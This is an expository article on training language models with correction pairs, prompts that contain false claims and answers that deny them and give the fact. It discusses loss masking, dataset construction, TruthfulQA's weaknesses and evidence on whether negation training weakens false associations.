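# Correction pairs: training a language model to reject specific false claims, and how far the corrections carry over

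## What a correction pair is and what it is meant to achieve

A correction pair is a training example for a language model in which the prompt contains a false claim and the answer denies the claim and gives the verified fact. Developers collect these pairs and train an existing model on them, hoping it will stop repeating or accepting the false claims.

A complete correction pair for the false claim that Thomas Edison invented the telephone has the prompt "When did Thomas Edison invent the telephone?" and the answer "Thomas Edison did not invent the telephone. Alexander Graham Bell received the patent for it on March 7, 1876." The first sentence of the answer is the denial, which has the form "X is not Y". The second is the replacement fact, which has the form "X is Z". The date comes from the National Archives' *Drawing for Improvements in Telegraphy*, a catalogue record of Bell's patent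 papers.

The replacement fact is deliberately limited to the grant of the telephone patent, which is a matter of record. Who invented the telephone has long been disputed, and the candidates include Antonio Meucci, Philipp Reis and Elisha Gray. Edison did improve the telephone with his carbon microphone, so the denial has to reject the false claim about him without denying that contribution.

Real training data contains examples of this kind. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) quotes one from the published data of Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The prompt is "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", and the answer begins by denying that Watt invented it.

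### What training on the pair does

A language model computes, for any stretch of text, a probability for each token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. In pre-training, developers adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token that actually follows in a very large body of text becomes more probable. The result is a system for completing text, and Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, describe a basic mismatch between that objective and the goal of following a user's instructions. Supervised fine-tuning narrows the gap. It is further training on example prompts and answers, and it lowers this loss:

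L = −Σ log p(answer token | prompt, earlier answer tokens)

The sum runs over the tokens of the answer. Each term is zero when the model gives the right token a probability of 1 and grows as that probability shrinks, so lowering L raises the probability of the answer. Chatterjee and colleagues also divide the sum by the total number of answer tokens in the data, which makes it an average.

In the Edison pair, much of the loss can come from a single token. After the words "Thomas Edison", a model that accepts the premise gives most of its probability to "invented". Suppose (the figures are made up) that it gives "did" only 0.02. That token adds −ln 0.02, or about 3.9, to the loss. The "not" that follows is nearly certain after "did", and at a probability of 0.95 it adds only about 0.05. Training therefore acts most strongly on "did", where the denial first differs from the false answer. Because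 the probabilities at each position sum to 1, raising the probability of "did" lowers that of "invented". But L has no term that directly penalizes the false answer and no term for any other prompt, so the effect on other prompts depends on how the change in the weights carries over to them.

The sum also leaves out the prompt tokens, a practice called loss masking. The model still reads these tokens and its answer depends on them, but the training does not make it more likely to produce them. Masking matters more than usual for a correction pair because the prompt contains the false claim. Without masking, training would also make the model more likely to write the question about Edison's invention of the telephone, including its false premise.

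Masking the prompt is only a convention, and there is some evidence against it for ordinary fine-tuning. Chatterjee and colleagues fine-tuned five models on three instruction data sets, using different weights for prompt and answer tokens across 525 runs. The conventional setting, 0 for the prompt and 1 for the answer, never had the best average over five benchmarks, and the best setting beat it by about 6.55 per cent on average. Part of that margin must come from selection, since the comparison sets one fixed choice against the best of many on the same benchmarks. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, found that a small prompt weight, between 0.01 and 0.5, helped on multiple-choice and short-answer tests when the training answers were short, as they usually are in correction pairs. Neither study focused on prompts built around a falsehood, so neither gives a developer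 of correction pairs much reason to stop masking.

Many fine-tuning experiments use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced. This method keeps the original weight matrix W₀ fixed and trains only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, so that W = W₀ + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an adapter of rank 16 (the length of the short side of B and A), it trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

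### Three things the model could learn

At least three outcomes would produce a low loss on the Edison pair, so we can only find out what the model has learned by asking it further questions.

The narrowest aim is to change the model's answer to the exact training prompt. The test is to ask the training question again: "When did Thomas Edison invent the telephone?" If the model denies that he did, this confirms little more than that the optimisation worked.

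A model may instead learn that the claim is false, however someone puts it. One way to test this is with the question "What gave Edison the idea for the telephone?", which rests on the same false claim but calls for a story, whereas the training prompt called for a date. If the model still denies the claim, the correction shows paraphrase transfer, meaning that it holds for wordings of the claim that were not in the training. This result needs some caution, because both questions contain "Edison" and "telephone", and a model could have learned to issue a denial whenever the two words appear together. The question "How did Edison improve the telephone?" helps check for this, because its premise is true and the model should not deny it.

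The broadest outcome is a habit of checking claims before answering. Testing for it requires a falsehood from outside the training data, such as "Why does cracking your knuckles cause arthritis?" If training on the Edison pair and others like it makes the model reject this claim too, the result is cross-claim transfer. The Edison pair contains no information about joints, so the model would have to rely on what it learned in pre-training. *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (Raza, Qureshi and colleagues, 2025) proposes training on such pairs as "model immunization". The proposal depends on cross-claim transfer because no list of claims can cover every falsehood. Passing the knuckle test does not prove that a model has the habit, since a model that has merely become quick to deny things will pass too. Such a model will also commit false rejections, as Tülu 3 did when it denied that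 Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

Paraphrase transfer can occur without cross-claim transfer, and the reverse is also possible. A model might reject the Edison claim in every wording but still accept the one about knuckles. Or it might reject claims more often in general but still accept the Edison claim when a question is insistent enough. Paraphrase transfer is enough for a developer who needs to remove one embarrassing error from a product, but a developer who hopes for a more truthful model also needs cross-claim transfer.

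### Why developers correct single claims

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) distinguish two kinds of false answer, using examples from GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. When asked for 1241 × 123, GPT-3 answered 14812. It had not learned multiplication from its training data, and a better model would make fewer errors of this kind. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues call the second kind an imitative falsehood, a false statement that is probable given the training text, typically because people write it often. A model that imitates the text better is more likely to give such an answer, and in their tests the largest models were generally the least truthful.

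That trend has since ended. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a 2025 post by the benchmark's makers, reports that performance now seems to improve with scale even in models that have had only pre-training. Those models still do substantially worse than chat models of similar general ability, which suggests that further training helps with misconceptions. This gap does not show that correction pairs are responsible, since developers combine many methods after pre-training.

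In 2021, Lin and colleagues reworded their questions as a check and found that the models' truthfulness scores did not change substantially. They took this as evidence that the errors are tied to the claims rather than to the wording of the questions. If so, a correction has to work across phrasings, because one that works for only a single phrasing leaves most of the error in place.

Users also introduce errors. A false presupposition is a false claim that a question takes for granted. The question about the date of Edison's telephone, for example, presupposes that Edison invented it, and a model that supplies a date endorses that claim. Presuppositions normally make communication more efficient, as *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) notes, and for the same reason they let misinformation enter a conversation without anyone asserting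 it.

How often this happens depends on how the user puts the question. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, took about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge and used queries at five strengths of presupposition for each. Applied to the Edison claim, their scale would look something like this:

| Strength | Example |
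|---|---|
| Neutral | Did Edison invent the telephone? |
| Mild | I think Edison invented the telephone. Is that right? |
| Unequivocal | Which documents show that Edison invented the telephone? |
| Writing request | Write an article on how Edison invented the telephone. |
| Writing demand | Write an article proving that Edison invented the telephone, and cite authorities. |

Even reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, failed to challenge 26 to 42 per cent of the false claims when averaged over the five strengths, and 37 to 70 per cent at the strongest level. These figures include non-committal answers as well as outright agreement. The models tested were those available in December 2025, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so newer systems may do better.

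Agreement rose with the strength of the presupposition for both true and false claims, which is more informative than the averages. The claims and the models stayed the same, and a missing fact would be missing at every strength, so much of the failure must come from how the model responds to a confident user. This supports the design of the correction pair, which puts the false claim in the prompt and trains the model's response to it. Training on the plain sentence "Bell received the telephone patent in 1876" might supply a missing fact, but it would give the model no example of contradicting a user.

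The same experiment shows that measuring accuracy only on false claims can be misleading. When Sathyanathan and colleagues switched on reasoning in Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, its accuracy on false claims rose from 54.7 to 67.2 per cent, but its accuracy on true claims fell from 76.8 to 69.8 per cent. Overall accuracy rose by less than three points.

### What TruthfulQA measures

TruthfulQA, a benchmark by Lin and colleagues, tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Its 817 questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories, and are ones that some people would answer falsely because of a mistaken belief. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" is a truthful answer to every question. Lin and colleagues therefore also scored whether answers were informative, meaning that they reduced the uncertainty raised by the question.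 The denial in a correction pair's answer can be truthful on its own, but the person who asked about the telephone also needs the correct fact to learn whose patent it was.

In 2021 the best model answered 58 per cent of the questions truthfully, compared with 94 per cent for a human participant, but those scores are now out of date. The test now also has a binary-choice version, in which the model picks between one correct and one incorrect answer. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* concluded that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model it tried, was probably already close to human performance on this version.

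In the binary-choice version, surface features of the answers can give away which one is correct, and this weakness matters a good deal for correction pairs. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six such features, including the length of an answer and the number of negations in it. The classifier never saw the questions, yet it told correct answers from incorrect ones 68.9 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. Negation was the most useful cue, and without the negation count accuracy fell to 62.5 per cent. According to the paper's project page, 25 per cent of the true answers open with a negation, against 6 per cent of the false ones.

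This is partly inherent in the test, as Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge, because "no" is often the right reply to a misconception. But correction pairs train a model to open its answers with a denial, so a model could score higher on TruthfulQA after such training by denying more often, without getting better at recognising falsehoods. Namjoo and colleagues have released a subset of 476 questions on which their classifier does barely better than chance. An improvement on that subset would be harder to attribute to a general preference for denials.

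## How correction pairs are built

To build a set of correction pairs, a developer collects false claims, verifies a correction for each one, writes the prompts and answers, and mixes the finished pairs with ordinary training data. The model immunization recipe of Raza and colleagues, in its revised version of January 2026, covers all of these steps and sets four requirements:

- Dosage: false claims make up only 5 to 10 per cent of the fine-tuning data.
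- Labelling: every false claim comes with an explicit correction.
- Quarantine: developers keep the false claims apart from all other training data until fine-tuning begins.
- Diversity: the claims cover a range of subjects and of ways to mislead.

### Collecting false claims

Fact-checking organisations are an obvious source of correction pairs because they publish a verdict and an explanation with each claim. Raza and colleagues took political claims from LIAR, a 2017 data set of rulings by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, and kept only those rated "false" or "pants-fire". Their health claims are COVID-19 myths and items from Health Feedback, a network of scientists who review health claims, and their science claims come from Snopes and AFP Fact Check. They derived the corrections from the fact-checkers' explanations.

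Fact-checkers choose claims that spread among people, and a given model may already reject many of these. Training on correction pairs for those claims changes the model little, because the loss is small when the model already gives the right answer. A developer can instead find the model's own errors by asking it questions and keeping the ones it gets wrong. *Inducing Epistemological Humility in Large Language Models* (Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel, 2026) describes R-Tuning, a method that sorts questions this way and trains the model to answer "I don't know" to the ones it missed. For a correction pair, the developer would supply a denial of the wrong answer and the fact that replaces it.

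It also helps to ask the model about the false claim directly. In *Won't Get Fooled Again*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3 whether tigers' eggs are bigger than chickens' eggs, and it answered that they are. When asked whether tigers lay eggs, it correctly answered no. A model that answers this way has the fact but doesn't use it to reject the question's premise, so the denial is the most important part of its correction pair. A model that gets both questions wrong also needs the missing fact.

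Developers can also pay people to invent false claims. Hu and colleagues did this for FalseQA, a data set of questions with false premises, because such questions are rare in ordinary text and those that occur tend to be hard for people to spot. The researchers wrote 29 questions and sorted them into eight types of error and six question formats. Twenty annotators then wrote more from a list of source words, keeping a balance across the types. The finished data set has 2,365 false-premise questions, many of them absurdities that nobody believes, such as "How long has the Sun been transparent?" Errors about historical events, such as "When did Zuckerberg start Google?", are the type closest to the Edison claim and make up 8.3 per cent. FalseQA therefore contains many questions for a model to contradict but few misconceptions that people really hold.

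Language models can produce false claims in large numbers. *NeoQA* (2025), a test set about fictional news events, prompts a model to put exactly one false premise into each question and to output the sentence from the evidence that contradicts it. Both rules would suit correction pairs, because a question with two false premises needs two denials, and a reviewer can check the correction against the contradicting sentence.

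Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel built the training set HypoTermInstruct around terms that do not exist, such as "Nano-Sync Fusion Technology". It grew out of an earlier test set, *HypoTermQA* (2024), in which each of 784 invented terms was paired with nine real ones and GPT-3.5 wrote questions that mention both. Such questions presuppose that the invented term refers to something. Nothing true can replace that presupposition, so these examples lack the replacement fact of a full correction pair.

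The quarantine rule applies as soon as the developer stores the claims, whatever their source. If a list of false claims gets into ordinary training data without its verdicts, the model trains on those claims as it would on any other text. Raza and colleagues want a log of every claim's source and label, so that an auditor can trace each claim from its origin to the finished model.

### Verifying the correction

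Verification has to cover the whole answer, because training raises the probability of every token in it, including the wrong ones. One FalseQA question asks where people launched the tennis match "in the 1200s", and the reference answer says that modern tennis did not exist in the 12th century. The denial is right, but the answer names the wrong century, since the 1200s are the 13th.

A correction pair may also label a true premise as false. Hu and colleagues give "Why carbon dioxide is composed of oxygen?" as an example of a false-premise question. Carbon dioxide does contain oxygen, so on a natural reading the premise omits carbon but isn't false. Training a model to reject it would teach the model to reject a true claim.

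A reviewer can catch such errors by splitting the answer into separate claims. The Edison answer contains three: that Edison did not invent the telephone, that Bell received the patent, and that he received it on March 7, 1876. The patent record is enough to check the two claims about Bell. The claim about Edison needs evidence from the history of the invention, because a patent shows who obtained legal protection, not who had the idea.

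Some corrections become outdated. The date of Bell's patent will not change, but a correction that names the holder of an office will be wrong once someone else takes office. The LIAR dataset was more than eight years old when Raza and colleagues revised their recipe, and a claim about unemployment or public debt that was false in 2017 may since have become true. To guard against this, a developer can store a date with each correction, include the date in the answer where the fact can change, and recheck the set before reusing it.

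Corrections that deny something exists are especially vulnerable to error. For HypoTermInstruct, Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel judged that the single search engine used to check the original test set was not enough to establish that a term does not exist. They searched with Google, Bing and Brave, looked through Dolma, a large open corpus of training text, and tried hyphenated and reordered versions of each term. These checks cut the list from 909 terms to 676, a drop of about a quarter. The remaining terms could still become real, for example if a company gave one of the names to a product. The researchers list this "temporal concept drift" as one limitation of their data.

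Checking a contested claim will not produce a correction that everyone accepts. Sometimes the answer can rely on a matter of record, as the Edison answer does with the patent. When it cannot, dropping the claim is safer. Raza and colleagues say they concentrate on debunked claims with broad scientific consensus and would admit more ambiguous ones only under human oversight. Their political claims fit this policy less well than their health and science claims, since a ruling on a politician's statement can depend on how the fact-checker reads it. They acknowledge that there are many edge cases and leave the matter open.

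### Writing the prompt

The same false claim can go into training in at least four formats, which differ in the text the model is given and in which tokens count towards the loss.

| Format | Text left out of the loss | Text that counts towards the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Bare claim | Thomas Edison invented the telephone. | That is false. Thomas Edison did not invent the telephone. Alexander Graham Bell received the patent for it on March 7, 1876. |
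| Yes/no question | Did Thomas Edison invent the telephone? | No, Thomas Edison did not invent the telephone. Alexander Graham Bell received the patent for it on March 7, 1876. |
| Question with a false presupposition | When did Thomas Edison invent the telephone? | Thomas Edison did not invent the telephone. Alexander Graham Bell received the patent for it on March 7, 1876. |
| Document with a verdict | None | Claim: Thomas Edison invented the telephone. Verdict: false. Alexander Graham Bell received the patent for it on March 7, 1876. |

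The bare claim is the easiest format to produce, because a fact-checker's database already consists of claims and explanations. In their first experiment, in 2025, Raza and colleagues trained the model to respond to each of 500 false claims with a refutation. However, users rarely type a claim without a question to find out whether it is true. If every bare claim in the training data is false, the model can also reach a low loss by answering "That is false" to any statement.

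A yes/no question asks whether a claim is true without assuming it is. Under Hu and colleagues' definition, "How many eyes does the sun have?" is a false-premise question, but "Does the sun have eyes?" is not. In the yes/no format, the first token of the answer largely determines whether the model accepts or rejects the claim. The training set therefore needs some questions whose answer is yes, such as "Did Alexander Graham Bell receive a patent for the telephone?" Otherwise, the model can learn to begin every answer with "No".

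A question with a false presupposition is closest to the situation the correction is meant for. Such questions are also easy to write from a template, but CoCoNot illustrates the risks of doing so. This data set, part of the training data for Tülu 3, has about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back against the user, according to Murray and colleagues. Around 250 of them ask about inventions credited to the wrong person, in the same form as the question about James Watt and the airplane. Within that group, the wording alone predicts the denial, so a model can get every example right without knowing who invented anything. Tülu 3's denial that Franklin invented the lightning rod is the kind of error that results.

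FalseQA has a safeguard against this shortcut. Annotators edited each false-premise question into one with a true premise, changing as little as possible, and also wrote an answer to the new question. For instance, "List a software that is developed by Edison" became the same request about Bill Gates. For the Edison pair, a suitable true-premise version is "When did Thomas Edison invent the phonograph?", with the answer 1877. Only one word differs, so the model needs facts about the two machines to tell the questions apart. Some edits in FalseQA are larger. The tennis question became one about where the French Open took place in 2021, which leaves the model other cues, such as the date.

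A document with a verdict is not a correction pair in the strict sense, because it has no prompt and no answer. The model trains on it as it does on pre-training text, and every token counts, including those of the false claim. The loss then contains terms such as

−log p("telephone" | "Claim: Thomas Edison invented the")

and lowering this term makes "telephone" more probable after those words. The verdict cannot offset it, because the model predicts from left to right and the word "false" comes only after the claim. With the verdict in front ("It is false that Thomas Edison invented the telephone"), the model can at least take the label into account, but it still trains on writing the claim. A developer who wants neither effect can mask the claim and train on the verdict and correction alone, which gives the bare-claim format under another name.

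The immunization recipe's diversity rule also applies to how prompts are phrased. Raza and colleagues list six patterns that make misinformation persuasive: hedged assertion, false presupposition, invented citations, emotive language, false balance, and timing that hints at causation. For the Edison claim, these would give prompts such as "Some experts believe that Edison invented the telephone" and "According to a Stanford study, Edison invented the telephone." This variety stops the model from tying the denial to one sentence, but the patterns also occur in true statements. "Most people credit Bell with the telephone, but others argue for Meucci" has the form of false balance but describes the dispute accurately. A set that includes these patterns therefore also needs true statements that follow each one.

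### Writing the answer

A bare denial would only partly satisfy the labelling rule. Raza and colleagues pair each claim with a correction so that the model learns to correct the user and not just refuse to engage. FalseQA's annotators were similarly told that an explanation must do more than negate the premise. Their explanations average 12.1 tokens and often give a reason instead of a replacement fact. For example, the explanation for the software question says that Edison was a physics inventor and not a computer scientist. Sometimes a reason is the best anyone can give, because some questions, such as one about the colour of human wings, have no true answer.

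In the first version of their paper, Raza and colleagues write that the loss function penalises the model for repeating or agreeing with a false claim. But the training they describe there teaches the model to respond to the claim with a refutation, and the ordinary fine-tuning loss for such an example includes no such penalty. Their phrase "direct negative supervision" describes the content of the examples better than the loss.

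Hu and colleagues did add a term to the loss, for a different purpose. In some of their experiments the model first wrote a label, "tricky question" or "true question", and then the explanation or answer. The label takes up so few tokens that the explanation would dominate an average over all of them. They therefore computed a second loss on the label alone and gave it equal weight:

L = L(whole answer) + L(label)

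If the label has two tokens and the explanation twelve, the label has about 14 per cent of the weight under the plain average and about 57 per cent with the added term. The same method could put more weight on the "No" or the "did" that opens the denial in a correction pair, but it would also strengthen any tendency to deny too readily.

GPT-4o, DeepSeek's R1 and Llama 3.1 405B wrote the answers for HypoTermInstruct. Each model had to describe the real term in the question and say that the invented one does not exist. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel kept an answer only if it mentioned both terms, said that the invented term does not exist and did not deny that the real one does. They discarded a question if all three models failed. R1 still failed on 1,069 of the 11,151 remaining questions and GPT-4o on 267, so even answers from strong models need this filtering.

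The rule against denying the real term helps catch false rejections in the training data, but none of the three conditions checks whether what the answer says about the real term is accurate. An answer could acknowledge that Nano-Sync Fusion Technology does not exist, get the facts about a real technology wrong, and still pass. Automatic filters like this check which terms the answer denies, so the rest of the answer needs a separate fact-check.

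### Mixing the pairs with ordinary data

Training only on correction pairs does nothing to keep a model answering ordinary questions, so developers mix the pairs with other examples. Raza and colleagues combined 1,611 false claims with 30,609 true question-answer pairs, so the false claims made up exactly 5.0 per cent of the 32,220 examples, the lower end of their range. However, their appendix lists 1,847 claims in the corpus, which would be 5.7 per cent with the same true pairs. The other 236 may have been held back for testing.

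The unit is a bigger problem than the count. The abstract gives the dose as 5 to 10 per cent of tokens, whereas the 5.0 per cent is a share of examples, and the two agree only if a false-claim example is as long as a true one. When the loss is an average over all answer tokens, as is common, the share of those tokens determines how much weight the corrections carry. Suppose that a correction has 40 answer tokens. If the true answers are short, at 5 tokens each, the corrections supply about 30 per cent of the trained tokens:

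(1,611 × 40) / (1,611 × 40 + 30,609 × 5) ≈ 0.30

If the true answers are 160 tokens long, the share falls to 1.3 per cent. These lengths are invented, but they show that a developer who copies the "5 per cent" without knowing the lengths could get a share several times higher or lower than intended.

Raza and colleagues settled on 5 to 10 per cent after comparing doses from 1 to 20 per cent, since higher doses added little benefit and somewhat reduced general knowledge. But with 30,609 true pairs, a dose of 20 per cent would take about 7,650 false claims, more than four times the number in the corpus by either count. To reach that dose, they would have had to repeat claims, generate new ones or use fewer true pairs, so the comparison probably varied something besides the dose.

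The training itself is cheap. The recipe uses QLoRA, a form of low-rank adaptation that stores the frozen weights at 4 bits each, and places adapters of rank 16 in the model's attention layers. Its scaling setting, alpha, is 32, which in the standard formulation multiplies the trained update by alpha divided by rank:

W = W₀ + (32/16) BA

The model goes through the data three times in batches of 16, with a learning rate of 0.0002 that declines along a cosine curve. This comes to roughly 6,000 updates and takes about two hours per model on one A100 graphics processor. An average batch contains 0.8 false claims, and if the examples are in random order, about 44 per cent of the batches contain none. Apart from the dose, Raza and colleagues did not tune these settings extensively, so they are only a workable starting point.

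The other data sets went into quite different mixtures:

| Data set | False content of the prompts | What the answers do | Size | Place in the training mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immunization corpus | Claims that fact-checkers found false | Correct the claim | 1,611 or 1,847 claims | 5.0 or 5.7% of examples |
| FalseQA | Invented false premises, each with a true twin | Explain why the premise is false | 2,365 question pairs | One batch of ordinary questions for each batch of FalseQA |
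| HypoTermInstruct | Terms that do not exist, next to real ones | Admit that the term does not exist and describe the real one | 11,151 questions | About 13% of examples |
| CoCoNot | Requests and premises to resist, including about 250 false inventions | Push back against the user | About 11,000 prompts | About 1.2% of 940,000 examples |

The shares are not directly comparable. FalseQA and HypoTermInstruct also contain true questions, so false premises make up less of the mixture than the last column suggests. For FalseQA, they are about a quarter of the examples if all batches are the same size. Hu and colleagues also reused the same ordinary questions for 30 batches in a row to find out how little general data would be enough. The 250 false inventions in CoCoNot are less than 0.03 per cent of Tülu 3's fine-tuning data, but they still affected how the model answers questions about inventors.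 Evidently, a group of examples can do harm even if it is a small share of the data, provided it dominates one kind of question.

Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel took more care than the others to make the effect of their data measurable. They removed an equal proportion of examples from each of seven ordinary instruction data sets and replaced them with their 8,961 training questions, so that the models with and without HypoTermInstruct trained on the same number of examples. They also split their data by topic, with 16 topics for training, two for validation and two for testing, and confirmed that no term from the training set appears in the validation or test sets.

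A developer of correction pairs must make the same split by claim before writing any prompts. If one wording of the Edison claim were used for training and another for testing, the test would measure how well the correction carries over to rewording rather than to new claims. Ordinary training data can also undermine the split if it overlaps with the test questions. In their 2025 experiment, Raza and colleagues mixed in some "truthful QA" data, for which they cite TruthfulQA, to preserve general knowledge. They tested that model on separate questions, which is necessary whenever a model is trained on a benchmark.

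## Whether learning "X is not Y" weakens the link between X and Y

Someone who reads "Thomas Edison did not invent the telephone" can stop connecting Edison with that invention. The case for training a language model on such sentences assumes that they have a similar effect on the model. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The model links X with Y, so it tends to produce Y in contexts about X.
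2. Training on "X is not Y" teaches the model that the link is false.
3. A model that has learned this avoids asserting the link in other contexts too.
4. Therefore, training on "X is not Y" makes the model less likely to assert the link anywhere.

Raza and colleagues use an argument like this against the objection that false claims in the training data will poison the model. They expect a model trained on labelled falsehoods to generate fewer falsehoods than a model that has never seen them. In support, they cite a study of "counterfactual" fine-tuning, but that study is about masked images in computer vision and provides little evidence about sentences.

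A model can link X and Y because the two names often occur together in text, or because it treats a relation between them as a fact. For popular misconceptions, the first kind of link usually exists, since people write the two names together so often. A denial contradicts the supposed fact but also puts the names together once more, so whether it weakens the link depends on which of these the model picks up from the sentence.

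### What the loss changes

At each position in the answer, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. If token i has logit zᵢ and probability pᵢ, the derivative of the loss at that position is

∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − 1 for the target token, and pᵢ for every other token.

Training moves the logits against the derivative, so the target's logit rises and its competitors' logits fall. Among the competitors, the most probable one gets the strongest push. With the made-up probability of 0.02 for "did" in the Edison pair, the upward push on "did" is 0.98. If "invented" had a probability of 0.90, the downward push on it would be 0.90.

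The later words of the denial matter much less. After "Thomas Edison did not invent the", the model can copy "telephone" from the question, so it may give the word a probability of 0.99, which leaves a push of only 0.01. In a document with no question before the sentence, the model might give "telephone" a probability of only 0.10, and the push of 0.90 would strengthen the association between Edison and the telephone, which the developer wants to weaken.

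In contexts outside the training data, any change comes through the weights that the contexts share. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper about models that refuse harmless requests, gives a formula for this effect, based on work by Ren and Sutherland. For a single output token, a small training step on the answer y to prompt x changes the log-probabilities after another prompt x′ by approximately

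Δ log π(· | x′) ≈ −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, y)

Here η is the learning rate, G is the list of derivatives given above, and A converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. K compares how the outputs for the two prompts depend on the weights. The push carries over to the new prompt if they depend on the weights in similar ways, and reverses if they depend on them in opposite ways. The loss on the training example does not determine which happens, so training on the denial could lower the probability of "Edison" after "The telephone was invented by", raise it, or leave it about the same.

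Some evidence suggests that words spread in this way. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained models on 1,320 short texts, one at a time. Each text contained one of 12 keywords. They compared how probable the keyword was in other sentences on the same theme before and after training. After training on a text that presented vermilion as the colour of joy, the model also became more likely to call sand, polluted water and human skin vermilion. The effect was much weaker in sentences on unrelated themes.

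Sun and colleagues could use a keyword's probability before training to predict how much it would spread to other contexts. Keywords with a probability below about 1 in 1,000 spread, while more probable ones hardly did. They did not study denials, but if the same holds there, a denial standing alone is more likely to spread the denied word than one that answers a question, because the question makes the word easy to predict.

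### What the replacement fact adds

An invented example shows how the two parts of the answer could affect a sentence that was not in the training data. Suppose that only three names can follow "The telephone was invented by", with logits of 2 for Edison, 1 for Bell and 0 for Gray. The probability of Edison is then

e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰) ≈ 66.5%

The table gives the probabilities after several possible effects of training, all of them invented.

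| Effect of training on this sentence | Edison | Bell | Gray |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| Replacement fact raises Bell by 1.5 | 35.9% | 59.2% | 4.9% |
| Bare denial strengthens the co-occurrence and raises Edison by 0.5 | 76.6% | 17.1% | 6.3% |
| Both of these changes together | 48.0% | 48.0% | 3.9% |
| Bare denial works as intended and lowers Edison by 1.5 | 30.7% | 50.6% | 18.6% |

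The replacement fact lowers the probability of "Edison" to 36 per cent without changing its logit, because "Bell" becomes more probable and leaves less probability for "Edison". A bare denial that only strengthens the co-occurrence raises the probability of "Edison" to 77 per cent. This could happen because the answer in the Edison pair opens with "Thomas Edison" straight after a question about the telephone, so training makes the name more probable at that point. When both changes occur, the probability of "Edison" still ends up lower than it was before training.

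Even when a bare denial works as intended and lowers Edison's share to 31 per cent, Gray's share doubles, because the denial doesn't indicate which of the other names is right. The replacement fact includes the right name, so training on it raises that name's share directly.

This helps only in sentences where the replacement fits. In "Edison's inventions include the phonograph and the", the alternative to "telephone" is a word like "light bulb", so making Bell more probable doesn't make "telephone" less probable. To find out whether the link has weakened, a developer should test it in both directions, from the telephone to Edison and from Edison to the telephone. Adding something Edison did invent to the answer might help with sentences that go from Edison to the telephone.

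### Early tests of negation

Training on "X is not Y" can teach a model that the link between X and Y is false only if "not" affects what the model learns. In early models, "not" often had very little effect even on what they predicted. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, gave five models pairs of sentences with a gap, such as "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___". The right answers differ, but the models ranked the possible answers in nearly the same order, with correlations above 85 per cent in most cases. The larger version of BERT, a Google model that fills gaps in text, put "fly" first in both sentences and gave it a slightly higher probability after "cannot".

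Kassner and Schütze point out that the models could not decline to answer, which makes the test harsher than a conversation. But they also found that mentioning a word could make a model produce it. When they put "Talk?" in front of "Birds can ___", BERT answered "talk". Wrong answers that BERT was already likely to give were especially effective, and in most cases adding them lowered its precision by more than 60 points on questions it had previously answered correctly. A denial has to mention the claim it denies, so this weakness also matters for correction pairs.

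The same paper includes a training experiment that is more relevant to the argument about denials. Kassner and Schütze trained a new BERT model from scratch on an artificial language with 200 subjects and ten pairs of opposite adjectives, using equal numbers of positive and negative sentences. For 70 per cent of the subjects, the training data contained both kinds of sentence. For the rest, it contained only one kind, and the model was tested on supplying the other. After training on "x is not bad", for example, it should complete "x is ___" with "good". The model reached an accuracy of 0.9 on the training sentences but only 0.2 on the test, so it had memorised the denials without learning what follows from them.

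When Kassner and Schütze fine-tuned BERT to classify sentences as true or false, it got every unseen sentence right. This is encouraging for correction pairs, which also train the model to judge claims. However, classifying a sentence as false is easier than avoiding it in free text. The model in the artificial experiment also had no other experience of language, whereas a current model has seen "not" in a wide variety of sentences before fine-tuning.

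### Co-occurrence and factual association

Pre-training on more text does not fully remove the difficulty. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2024), Zhang, Li and Wu fine-tuned versions of LLaMA 3 and Gemma on facts about invented places, such as that Copperton is the capital of Andoria. One set of texts stated each fact directly, in ten different wordings. The other set only implied each fact. For example, a passage might give the colours of three cities and then mention the colour of the country's capital, so that the capital's name appeared with the country no more often than the other two cities' names did.

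To find out what the models had learned, Zhang and colleagues compared the probability of the answer with and without a negation:

negation ratio = p("Copperton" | "The capital city of Andoria is") / p("Copperton" | "The capital city of Andoria is not")

A model that has learned the fact should give a ratio well above 1. After training on the direct statements, the logarithm of the ratio was 0.003 or less in all three models, so "not" made almost no difference. The models had learned to produce "Copperton" whenever "capital" and "Andoria" came before it. After training on the implied facts, the logarithm was between 1.6 and 3.4.

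The difference also appeared when the models had to use the facts. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.

| Test | Trained on direct statements | Trained on implied facts |
|---|---|---|
| Simple question about the fact | 100 | 100 |
| Multiple choice | 58.2 | 98.8 |
| Question in the reverse direction | 52.5 | 97.5 |
| Question that combines two facts | 38.8 | 92.5 |

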